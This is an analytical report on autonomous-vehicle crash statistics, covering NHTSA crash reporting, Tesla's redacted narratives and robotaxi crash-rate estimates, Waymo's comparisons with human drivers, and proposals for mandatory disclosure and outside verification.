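The order's main limitation is that companies do not have to report how many cars they run or how far those cars drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. NHTSA describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for defects, not a way to compare technologies, and in May it declined to add mileage to the required data. It can still ask a company for mileage during an investigation.

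The counts are easy to misread without mileage. Waymo and Zoox have filed more than 2,700 reports since 2021, far more than Tesla has for its robotaxis. But Waymo had 577 vehicles registered in Texas alone in May 2026, compared with Tesla's 42, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026).

*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) put Tesla's share of the whole industry's Level 2 crash reports at about 85 per cent, or nearly 4,000 crashes. Lambert thought Tesla's customers probably also drove the most miles with assistance on. Tesla is also better at finding out about crashes, because its cars send it data, while some carmakers depend on customers to tell them. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes. If one learns of 95 and the other of 20, the second will look almost five times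 as safe. NHTSA warns readers about these differences in how carmakers learn of crashes on *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where it publishes the data.

Trends over time have the same problem. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted a record 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. Motorhead counted 950 crashes with airbag deployments in the first nine months of 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. But Tesla's lifetime FSD mileage rose from 6.4 billion in November 2025 to 10 billion in May 2026, so the count would have climbed steeply even if the crash rate per mile had not changed. The crash totals also include Autopilot, and the public cannot separate the two systems because Tesla hides which one was on.

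### What Tesla blacked out

A company can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative describing the crash. NHTSA considers everything else on the form to be the kind of information police already make public.

These requests rely on federal law that protects confidential business information. The Supreme Court made such claims easier to establish in 2019, when it ruled in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that a company need not prove substantial competitive harm if it normally keeps the information private and the government has promised to do the same. NHTSA cites that case in the order and states that it does not promise to keep the rest of the form private.

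NHTSA tells companies to bracket only the confidential words in a narrative. Tesla blacked out the entire narrative in 99.9 per cent of its Level 2 reports, by Lambert's count, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost nothing. Tesla also blacked out the narratives in its robotaxi reports for nearly a year, although Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility all published detailed accounts.

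Once a company properly requests confidentiality for a crash narrative, NHTSA withholds the text until its chief counsel rules on the claim. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA why it let Tesla redact every detail when the agency seemed to have the power to refuse. Three weeks earlier, NHTSA had written that the law barred it from releasing confidential information, but that it would keep reviewing what companies had marked as confidential.

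Tesla argued that it would "suffer financial harm" if the robotaxi details became public, because competitors could use them to judge its progress, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. This is partly fair, because a narrative can reveal which manoeuvres a company's software gets wrong. But a rival learns very little from a report that a truck rear-ended a Tesla at a stop sign, and Waymo publishes its narratives even though it has at least as much to lose.

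In May 2026 Tesla withdrew its confidentiality claims for all 17 robotaxi crashes it had reported by then. The unredacted narratives mostly reflected well on Tesla. In seven of the 17 crashes, another road user had hit a Tesla that was stopped or moving forward at 2 mph. Tesla continued to redact its reports on crashes of customers' cars, which include all the fatal crashes described below.

### Matching the redacted reports

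Lambert and his colleagues at Electrek have been trying to identify the crashes in the redacted reports. Tesla leaves the city, month, car model, road type, speed and time of day visible. The reporters convert the time to the local time zone, compare it with the time police gave, and check that the place, car and outcome also match. Two fatal crashes involving the same model in the same city within minutes of each other would be rare, so a match on all these points is strong evidence that Tesla and the police are describing the same crash.

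*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two of the matches. On 6 October 2025 a Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida, where a lorry clipped it and pushed it into another lorry. On 31 October another Model 3 stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 a.m., and a pickup truck hit it from behind. Both drivers died. In its reports, Tesla gave both cars' speed as zero and confirmed that a driver-assistance system had been engaged. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes three further matches.

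A match shows that the system was on within 30 seconds of a fatal crash, a detail that local news reports had not mentioned. It does not show what the system did. In the Florida and Arizona crashes, the software may have stopped the car for no reason or because the driver was no longer responding, or the driver may have braked. The hidden narratives may contain the answer.

### The Austin estimate

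In February 2026, Electrek made the best-known attempt to calculate a crash rate from the reports. Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin, and Electrek estimated that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles, which works out to one crash every 57,000 miles. Fortune reported the figure in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) and *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026).

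The "4x" comes from Tesla's estimate that the average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. Gioino also used about 500,000 miles per crash, which is close to the human rate for police-reported crashes. The table adds two benchmarks that are easier to meet. One is the rate of minor off-highway collisions implied by Tesla's national figures, which is a better comparison for a city taxi. The other is Templeton's estimate of one "ding" every 100,000 miles. The 95 per cent range for a count of 14 is about 8 to 23, using the same Poisson method as for test mileage earlier.

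| Human benchmark | Miles per crash | Expected in 800,000 miles | Tesla's 14 as a multiple (95 per cent range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 500,000 | 1.6 | 8.8 (4.8 to 15) |
| Minor collisions, all roads | 229,000 | 3.5 | 4.0 (2.2 to 6.7) |
| Minor collisions off highways | 165,000 | 4.8 | 2.9 (1.6 to 4.8) |
| Dings | 100,000 | 8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.9) |

Chance alone cannot explain the first three gaps, but the result varies fivefold depending on the benchmark. When the estimate came out, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could tell which benchmark was right, because Tesla was still withholding the narratives in its crash reports from the public.

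*Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduced the reports in May. Many describe contacts that a human driver would never report. A Tesla touched a kerb at 2 mph while parking, another backed into a pole at 1 mph, and a pedicab clipped the mirror of a third at a red light. Perhaps four of the 14 crashes would have led to a police report with a human driver: a rear-end collision after which the safety monitor sought medical care, a crash into a fence that caused a minor injury, a sideswipe by a city bus, and a collision with a car reversing the wrong way in a car park. Four crashes in 800,000 miles is one per 200,000 miles, but with so few crashes the true figure could be one per 80,000 to 730,000 miles, approximately. That range includes the human figure of one per 500,000 miles, so the data do not support the claim that Tesla's cars crashed eight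 or nine times as often as human drivers.

Alvarez labels six of the 14 crashes as caused by somebody else, seven as Tesla's system hitting something, and one as caused by a remote operator. The labels are debatable, since the seven include a collision with a dog that ran into the road. Excluding the six would also require excluding crashes caused by others from the human benchmark.

The mileage is uncertain too. Tesla had reported about 700,000 paid miles up to November, and Electrek extrapolated from there to mid-January. In at least seven of the 14 crashes, the car had no passenger. If "paid" miles are only those with a passenger, the estimate includes those crashes but not the miles driven without passengers. If a third of all miles were driven without a passenger, the total would be 1.2 million miles and the rate one crash per 86,000 miles.

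All 14 crashes happened with a safety monitor in the car. The monitors may have prevented others, so the record may understate how often Tesla's cars would crash without them.

Tesla did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The closest it came to answering was Elluswamy's July statement that any reported driverless incidents involved others hitting a stationary Tesla.

### The driverless cars and the Cybercab

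Outsiders could check that statement against later reports. Motorhead counted three driverless crashes in May 2026. Electrek described three Tesla robotaxi crashes from that month, and another vehicle hit the Tesla in only one of them. In the other two, a Tesla drove into a chain across a car-park entrance in Dallas, and a remote operator drove one into a hidden tree stump in Houston. If these are the same three crashes Motorhead counted, Elluswamy was wrong about two of them, though both were minor.

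NHTSA released its newest data on 16 November 2026, according to AutoPro's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026). Motorhead counted 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025 from this data, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. Electrek also reported "over 40". The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, which gives one crash per 83,000 miles, with a 95 per cent range of about 56,000 to 130,000. That rate is no worse than the Austin estimate, even though these cars had no monitor to intervene.

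Tesla's mileage figures contradict Motorhead's conclusion that robotaxi crashes were growing faster than mileage. Motorhead pointed to a jump from three driverless crashes a month to nine in August and six in September. The driverless cars had covered 380,000 miles by the July earnings call. Even if they had reached 500,000 by the end of that month, the rate would have improved from one crash per 56,000 miles to one per 100,000 in August and September. The improvement may be luck, and late reports could still reduce it, but there is no sign that the crash rate got worse.

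The November release also contained the first eight crashes of the Cybercab. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, explains that only four of the cars were driverless, all in Austin. The other four were test cars with steering wheels and human supervisors, in Austin, Lehi, Philadelphia and Tampa. Headlines about eight crashes in the two months since the taxi service opened therefore gave twice the number that involved driverless cars. Motorhead's count of 19 monitored crashes probably leaves out some of these test-car crashes, because Tesla had already reported 17 others by March.

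The driverless Cybercabs were moving at about 5 mph or less when they crashed. Accounts of the injuries differ. Loynds mentions a 5 mph crash in Austin that led to a hospital visit, while Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that both injury crashes happened in faster tests with a human driver. Tesla has not published separate mileage for the Cybercab, so nobody can say whether four crashes is a high number for the distance driven.

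### Finding defects

The reports are much more useful for finding particular faults than for measuring safety, because two or three crashes can reveal a fault without any mileage figure. Eight months before the Tesla in Dallas hit a chain, another had turned into a car park in Austin and hit one at nearly the same speed. Other robotaxis had clipped a protruding trailer hitch and the bed of a parked tow truck. An engineer would reasonably suspect that the software has trouble detecting thin or protruding objects. Electrek suspects that radar or ultrasonic sensors would have helped, which is plausible but only a guess.

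NHTSA can follow up a pattern like this by inspecting cars, demanding data or opening an investigation that may end in a recall. It rejected a proposal in 2026 to stop collecting Level 2 reports because, it says, they have already informed many investigations.

By November 2026 the narratives also described five crashes in which a remote operator was driving the Tesla, usually because it had stopped and could not continue by itself. Tesla had not publicized this weakness. In the first two crashes, a car hit a fence in July 2025 and another hit a construction barricade in January 2026. According to Motorhead, Tesla did not record a remote driver on the form in two of the five reports, so only the narrative shows who was in control. No Waymo or Zoox report describes a remote operator driving at the time of a crash. Waymo told Senator Markey that its remote staff advise the car but do not drive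 it. It has a tool for moving a stuck car at 2 mph, which it said it had used only in training.

Electrek noted that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, and Loynds repeated the point. This is true by definition, because a takeover that goes well produces no crash report. Tesla does not disclose the total number of takeovers, so readers cannot tell whether the five crashes came from ten takeovers, which would be a terrible record, or from ten thousand, which would be a good one.

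## Matched comparisons with human drivers

Waymo publishes how far its cars drive in each city with nobody at the wheel, a figure the federal crash reports leave out. Researchers can use this to calculate Waymo's crash rate and compare it with the rate for people driving in the same places. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the company's safety data page.

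### How the comparison works

Researchers need a crash count and a mileage for Waymo, and the same two numbers for human drivers:

reduction in crashes = 1 − (Waymo crashes ÷ Waymo miles) ÷ (human crashes ÷ human miles)

For Waymo, they use only driverless miles and the crashes that happened during them, so no safety driver can have improved the record.

Researchers must also decide what counts as a crash, and the decision can reverse the result. Waymo has had to report contacts that most people would never mention, whereas human crashes enter state records only when the police write a report. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurer-funded IIHS, examined about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Waymo had reported 372 crashes on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per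 million miles, so comparing the two rates directly would make Waymo's look 83 per cent higher. The researchers judged that only 64 of the 372 crashes were serious enough for a person to report. That gives a rate of 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the human rate.

Waymo mostly avoids such judgements by choosing outcomes that are hard to overlook, such as an airbag going off or a serious injury. When it counts injuries of any severity, it also raises the human figure to account for unreported crashes. If 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, as NHTSA estimates, the true number is the reported number divided by 0.68, or 47 per cent higher. Waymo's latest figure is 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Without the correction, it would be 74 per cent.

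Comparisons can also mislead when the two crash rates use different units. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi company, like each of those drivers, counts its crashes against only its own miles, so the human benchmark must count vehicles in crashes. In 2022 Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles, and police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles.

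Templeton and Gioino both used a human figure of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, which counts each crash once, however many drivers are involved. An average driver is in one about every 300,000 miles. On that benchmark, Tesla's 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin come to 5.3 times the human rate instead of 8.8, and excluding trivial crashes would lower the ratio further.

Finally, the human and Waymo figures have to cover similar roads. Waymo uses human crash and mileage data from the counties where it operates, counts only passenger vehicles, and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven little. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis*, derived the underlying rates from police records. Waymo then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile.

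### What the studies found

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, covered the first 7.1 million driverless miles, up to October 2023. In the 2024 journal version, Waymo's cars had 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers and 80 per cent fewer injury crashes. The researchers counted a crash as police-reported when the crash form left it unclear whether the police were investigating, which worked against Waymo.

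*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles of Waymo driving, enough to divide the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction relative to human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and this is still true in Waymo's data to June 2026. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had 404 injury crashes of this type, and Waymo had 15. Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes against an expected 169, a much smaller reduction, and these now make up nearly half of its injury crashes.

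Teoh and colleagues could tell which car struck the other. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often per mile than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40 per cent less often, but with 13 such crashes the true difference could be zero. These figures don't support the suspicion that robotaxis brake oddly and so get hit from behind more often than human drivers.

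Insurance claims provide a different measure, because they are filed by people seeking compensation and do not depend on Waymo's crash reports. Luigi Di Lillo of the reinsurance company Swiss Re led a study of claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that the study found nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, 88 and 92 per cent fewer than for human drivers in the same areas. Compared only with recent models of human-driven cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. Liability claims leave out many crashes in which the other driver was plainly at fault, so they are a better measure of the crashes Waymo causes than of all the crashes its cars are in.

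| Source | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Di Lillo and colleagues | 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | 88 per cent | 77 to 95 |
| Di Lillo and colleagues | 25.3 million | Injury claims | 92 per cent | 71 to 99 |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crashes a person would report | 68 per cent | 60 to 75 |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Injury crashes | 81 per cent | 68 to 89 |
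| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82 per cent | 77 to 85 |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82 per cent | 79 to 85 |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95 per cent | 85 to 99 |

The ranges for the claims and for Waymo's latest data come from a simple Poisson calculation that treats the human rate as exact. They account for chance variation but not for a badly chosen benchmark.

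Teoh and colleagues found 76 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. (In Austin the rate was 3 per cent higher, based on two crashes.) Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggested that differences in what people report to the police might explain the San Francisco figure. Teoh and colleagues' data give this some support. Police in the Phoenix area recorded 3.5 crashes for every one with an injury, compared with only 1.9 around San Francisco. Many minor human crashes around San Francisco may therefore have gone unrecorded, which would make the human benchmark there too low.

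Geography is probably a bigger reason. IIHS used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the dense city itself. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes in Phoenix is 1.33 per million miles, the same as IIHS's, and the two nearly agree in Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is about 4.6 and IIHS's is 1.27. Waymo's better matches where its cars drove, but it requires human mileage for small parts of a city, and any error in that mileage directly affects the benchmark. Even the official mileage totals can be erratic. Human mileage supposedly rose by 28 per cent in the San Francisco area in 2024 and fell by 18 per cent in Phoenix.

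### Comparing crashes without mileage

In another paper, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Doyeon Jang asked whether automated driving systems (ADS) have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. This comparison needs only crash reports, not mileage, so it can include companies that keep their mileage private.

Jang reduced 3,773 federal filings to 2,450 separate incidents and had a language model sort each narrative into the categories that NHTSA uses for human crashes. The comparison with human drivers used the 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human crashes, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. The ranges depend on which incidents were considered serious enough to include. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the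 automated car hit another vehicle about one-eighth as often as it was hit.

The mix of crash types cannot show whether the total is high or low, as Jang acknowledges, but combining it with the overall crash rate gives a rate for each type. If a fleet has 68 per cent fewer crashes overall, and the share involving only one vehicle is half the usual figure, its rate of single-vehicle crashes is 84 per cent lower. Teoh and colleagues, who read the reports themselves, found that Waymo's rate of single-vehicle crashes was 85 per cent lower.

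The finding about turning is less secure, because the public forms have no field that could confirm the model's classification. Jang also found that the model's answers tended to match the companies' point of view. The model identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the form indicated that the automated car had hit the other party. Jang therefore used the form's own fields for the rear-end result. Companies fill in those fields too, but a record of front bumper damage leaves less room for interpretation than a written description.

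### How independent the studies are

Waymo's researchers wrote the studies covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. Both passed peer review at *Traffic Injury Prevention*, so outside experts examined the method, but reviewers do not audit a company's mileage records. Swiss Re had its own reason to get the claims study right, since insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. However, four of the claims study's six authors had also worked on Waymo's 7.1-million-mile study.

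The study by Teoh and colleagues is more independent. None of its three authors is a Waymo employee, although two had helped Waymo staff write research guidelines. It was still awaiting journal publication in July 2026. All three authors reviewed the crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They counted "maybe" as yes. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if they had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 crashes they judged too minor for a police call, which is hard to believe.

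The mileage did have to come from Waymo. Overstating it would make Waymo's crash rate look too low, but a modest error could not account for the whole difference from human drivers, because the true distance would have to be about 16 million miles instead of 50 million for the two rates to be equal.

Anyone can repeat much of the work. The files Waymo releases include its mileage in each location and a list of crashes matched to their federal report numbers (Waymo, 2025). Readers can look up a crash and, if they disagree with how Waymo classified it, recalculate the rate. Jang's analysis required no help from any company. Outsiders cannot replay the sensor recordings or check that Waymo has reported every crash, though NHTSA can investigate a company it suspects of omitting crashes.

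### The RAVE checklist

*RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), short for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation checklist, gives fifteen recommendations for studies that compare the crash records of automated cars and human drivers. The recommendations came from a two-day meeting in Washington in January 2024.

Under the recommendations, researchers should match crashes and mileage on both sides, prefer outcomes they can measure directly, and calculate the uncertainty. When they can't remove a bias, they should test how much it matters or choose the assumption that makes the automated car look worse. They should also name their data sources, describe the cars and where they drove, and explain each step well enough for someone with the same data to repeat it.

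The checklist also warns against assuming that a car with few minor crashes will have few deadly ones. It calls for crashes per mile instead of Tesla's preferred miles per crash. Suppose one car averages 1 million miles between crashes against a benchmark of 750,000, and another averages 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both beat their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25 per cent fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50 per cent fewer.

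Seven of the fifteen authors worked for companies developing self-driving vehicles, four of them for Waymo. The others came from insurers, universities and research institutes. The recommendations are still sensible, and some make a company's results look worse. But none requires an outside author or the release of raw data, so a company can follow the checklist and still be the only one able to calculate its results.

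### The sceptics' case

David Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, made the case against Waymo's claims in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (January 2026), six months before the IIHS study. He had interviewed researchers outside the industry, and several were unconvinced.

Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. That is one fatal crash per 64 million miles, while Americans drive about 80 million miles for every death. Raifman, Koopman and Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, agreed that Waymo had driven too few miles for a clear conclusion. Koopman thought it would take around 2 billion.

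Raifman's comparison also mixes units, because it counts Waymo's cars in fatal crashes but counts deaths for everybody else. Teoh and colleagues list 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about 2.8 fatal crashes over Waymo's 127 million miles. Waymo's two is slightly better than average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. By June 2026 the expected number had risen to six, while Waymo's count of crashes involving a death or a serious injury was three. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 15 per cent chance of three or fewer fatal crashes.

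Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's Mcity test centre, objected that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. He thought it unfair to compare them with people who also use highways. That is a good objection to comparisons with a national average, but Waymo and IIHS both exclude freeways from the human figures. The roads still differ. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes. A fifth of the human crashes were on roads with limits above 45 mph, but none of Waymo's were. Slower roads probably help Waymo most in the figures for serious injuries. Its cars do not seem to have driven only at easier times of day, since 41 per cent of their crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent for people.

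Koopman raised the problem that Waymo's cars often have nobody inside to be hurt. About half of their miles in California are driven without passengers. For this reason alone, he expected robotaxis to do only a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82 per cent, even though airbags go off in empty cars too.

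The reply is convincing about crashes but less so about injuries. Crashes of automated cars hurt someone less often than crashes of human-driven cars, and Jang found that empty cars explained about 42 per cent of the difference. In the IIHS data, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. If those cars had carried people who were hurt as often as those in the occupied cars, and if every crash of unknown severity had caused an injury, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 60 per cent instead of 81 per cent.

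Liu also suspected that robotaxi passengers would neglect to wear seat belts. Five of the 33 occupied Waymos in the IIHS study had at least one unbelted person, but the sample is too small to tell whether that rate is unusual.

A benchmark of average drivers includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, as well as many people driving old cars. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating this benchmark does not make a car "safe", but argue that it shows how self-driving cars compare with the way people really drive. Waymo would also like to use sober, attentive drivers as a benchmark, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

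The IIHS figures allow a rough test of how much bad drivers affect the comparison. If they caused half of all human crashes while driving hardly any of the miles, excluding them would lower the human rate from 4.06 to 2.03 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 1.28 would still be 37 per cent lower. The claims study tests the effect of old cars more directly, and Waymo's advantage was only two percentage points smaller when compared with recent models.

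Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a company cannot call its car safe without describing the "human babysitting" behind it. Zipper says Waymo's remote staff occasionally take the controls, but the company denied this to Senator Markey. Waymo also cites an audit by the German certification company TÜV SÜD, which found that its remote assistance met industry standards. The journalist Junko Yoshida replied that nobody outside the company seems to know how many cars each helper looks after. The published crash rate measures the cars and their helpers together. Passengers need to know that rate, but it could get worse if Waymo gave each helper more cars.

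Koopman also wants companies to restart their counts after major software updates, because one bad release could turn the cars into "a death machine" overnight. Victor answered that Waymo tests every major update before release. Waymo adds on its safety page that splitting the miles into small portions would make the results less certain. That argument was stronger when the cars drove less. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles up to March 2026, so its cars covered about 50 million in the following three months, as many as in the entire IIHS study. Human drivers would have had about 190 injury crashes over that distance, so Waymo could now publish a useful injury rate every quarter.

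Liu's most general complaint was that he had not seen "any unbiased, transparent analysis" and did not have the raw data. Waymo responded by pointing to the data it offers for download. The IIHS study has since addressed part of the complaint, because IIHS researchers chose their own method and read the reports themselves. Eric Teoh told Claims Journal that it was fair to say Waymo's cars had "lower crash rates than humans in the areas they operate". Liu had also asked for experiments with controlled weather and road conditions, which crash records cannot provide.

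Zipper's last argument would apply even to a very safe robotaxi. If automated cars are 20 per cent safer per mile but lead to 30 per cent more driving, crashes rise by 4 per cent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Waymo says total driving would have to grow by more than 80 per cent to cancel its benefit. The margin is much larger where its cars replace human driving, because at its claimed rate 5.6 robotaxi miles would produce as many injury crashes as one human mile. But a robotaxi ride that replaces a train journey adds some risk however well the car drives, and a crash rate per mile does not measure how often that happens.

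### What the same study would need from Tesla

Joseph Young of IIHS told Zipper that there was too little data on robotaxis from Tesla or Amazon's Zoox "to draw any conclusions". In July, Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reported that Waymo was still the only major operator to release its driverless mileage voluntarily.

Tesla has announced total miles, but a researcher would need them broken down by city, by month, by whether they were driven on freeways, and by whether the ride had a safety monitor. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require most of this data from every company. They also want the crash form to show who was driving immediately before impact, which matters for Tesla because its remote operators have crashed cars.

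Most of the other materials already exist. Texas keeps police records of human crashes, and IIHS has used them to calculate a rate of 3.48 crashed vehicles per million miles on Austin's ordinary roads. Motorhead counted 24 driverless Tesla crashes in nearly 2 million miles. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about seven over the same distance. Tesla's rate was more than three times the human rate if a person would have reported all 24 crashes to police, but lower if a person would have reported only five, though a difference that small could easily be luck. Tesla now releases the crash narratives, so somebody could read all 24 and judge which ones a person would have reported.

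FSD in customers' cars needs a different kind of study. Scanlon and colleagues limited their checklist mainly to Level 4 fleets because a human driver complicates the comparison. Researchers would need to know when and why drivers switched FSD on or off, and what happened in the minute afterward.

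## Who should check the figures, and how

Whitfield had to sue for the data behind the 40 per cent claim. Goodall could not find out why Tesla's crash rates changed so much in 2023. Anyone who wants to repeat the IIHS study for Tesla's robotaxis still needs the cars' mileage by city. In all three cases, Tesla had the missing numbers and no rule required it to publish them.

### The case for compulsory checks

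A company that publishes its own crash rate holds the crash and mileage records, chooses the definitions, and earns more if the rate looks low. This justifies an outside check even if everyone at the company is honest, because several defensible choices can add up to a misleading figure. When Benedetti changed one definition so that both sides of the comparison counted airbag crashes, Tesla's tenfold advantage shrank to about threefold.

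Buyers who doubt a safety claim can decline to buy, but much of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it, such as cyclists, who can't choose which cars drive past them. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal argue in the June 2026 letter published by Markey's office that if people buy or ride in automated cars because of claims they can't check, more of those cars will be on the road than the facts justify. They call this "a classic market failure". Careful companies also lose, because customers can't tell their figures from inflated ones.

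Voluntary publication solves only part of the problem. Waymo releases its mileage, but a company with a bad record has the least reason to do the same. Lawsuits take years, and none of the suits over Tesla's promises tested its statistics.

A company can also mislead regulators if it controls what they see. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the victim 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

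All this supports giving outsiders access to the evidence, but it doesn't settle who should check it, or whether they should do so before or after the cars go on sale.

### Compulsory disclosure

Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to make companies report their mileage, fleet size, crash severity, road types and operating conditions, along with the data and method behind any public safety claim. They also wanted companies to report some events that are not crashes, such as blocking an ambulance or passing a stopped school bus. The senators noted that NHTSA does not require companies to have their public statistics validated, peer-reviewed or independently verified. Their proposal would not have required this either, but it would have given outsiders the information to check the statistics themselves.

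The letter gave NHTSA until 6 July to answer five questions, including whether it had ever evaluated Tesla's claims or asked for the data behind them. Kirkham reports in *US senators ask for review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' safety data* that the agency said it had received the letter and was reviewing it.

NHTSA could do what the senators asked without a new law, because it can already order any company to file reports. But three weeks earlier, the agency had decided to leave its crash-reporting order unchanged. It had received fourteen comments, including some from IIHS, Consumer Reports and the Texas and Virginia transport departments, and most raised problems with what companies must report. NHTSA answered that many of the proposed changes would add to companies' work or require a costly overhaul of the system. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, and the public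 could then comment on its scope.

California has gone further. Its April 2026 rules require companies to report total mileage for both test cars and cars in commercial service. Companies must also send the state their crash reports in the federal format, even if the federal government drops its own requirement.

Companies must now report immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a human has to drive or retrieve it. The California State Assembly paper says the DMV used to learn of these only from social media and the news. Each report must give the length of the stop and state whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, stopped on railway tracks or was one of several stuck at once. That last detail would reveal a shared software fault, which may not show up in a crash rate.

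The DMV also now has more ways to respond to bad figures. Before, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did either. Now it can limit a company's fleet size, area or hours, or require a person in the car. It can lift these restrictions when the company supplies data showing it has fixed the problem. This is close to what Kalra and Paddock recommended, which was rules that tighten or loosen as evidence arrives.

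California's minimum test mileage can keep out a company that has barely tested its cars, but it is too low to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. A company needs 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can offer rides in ordinary cars, according to the California DMV. Even 100,000 miles without a crash would rule out only crash rates higher than one per 33,000 miles, which is about nine times the average driver's rate of police-reported crashes.

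The safety case is supposed to supply the rest of the evidence. Covington, an American law firm, says it must cover at least 14 areas and that the DMV will assess its substance, with help from outside experts if it wants. NHTSA, by contrast, has only encouraged companies to submit voluntary self-assessments, which it neither approves nor comments on. California will grant a commercial permit if it is satisfied the car poses no "unreasonable risk". The rules don't define that term, so two careful officials could read the same safety case and disagree.

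These rules may not last. The California Teamsters, a union, have promised to sue, and Covington reports that leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn or negate them. The rules also leave out FSD in customers' cars, so they would not have forced Tesla to produce the data behind its most disputed statistics.

### Approval before sale

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA checks them afterwards. In the European Union, a national authority must approve a vehicle or driver-assistance system before it goes on sale. On 10 April 2026 the Dutch authority, RDW, approved FSD (Supervised) for use in the Netherlands after examining it for more than a year and a half.

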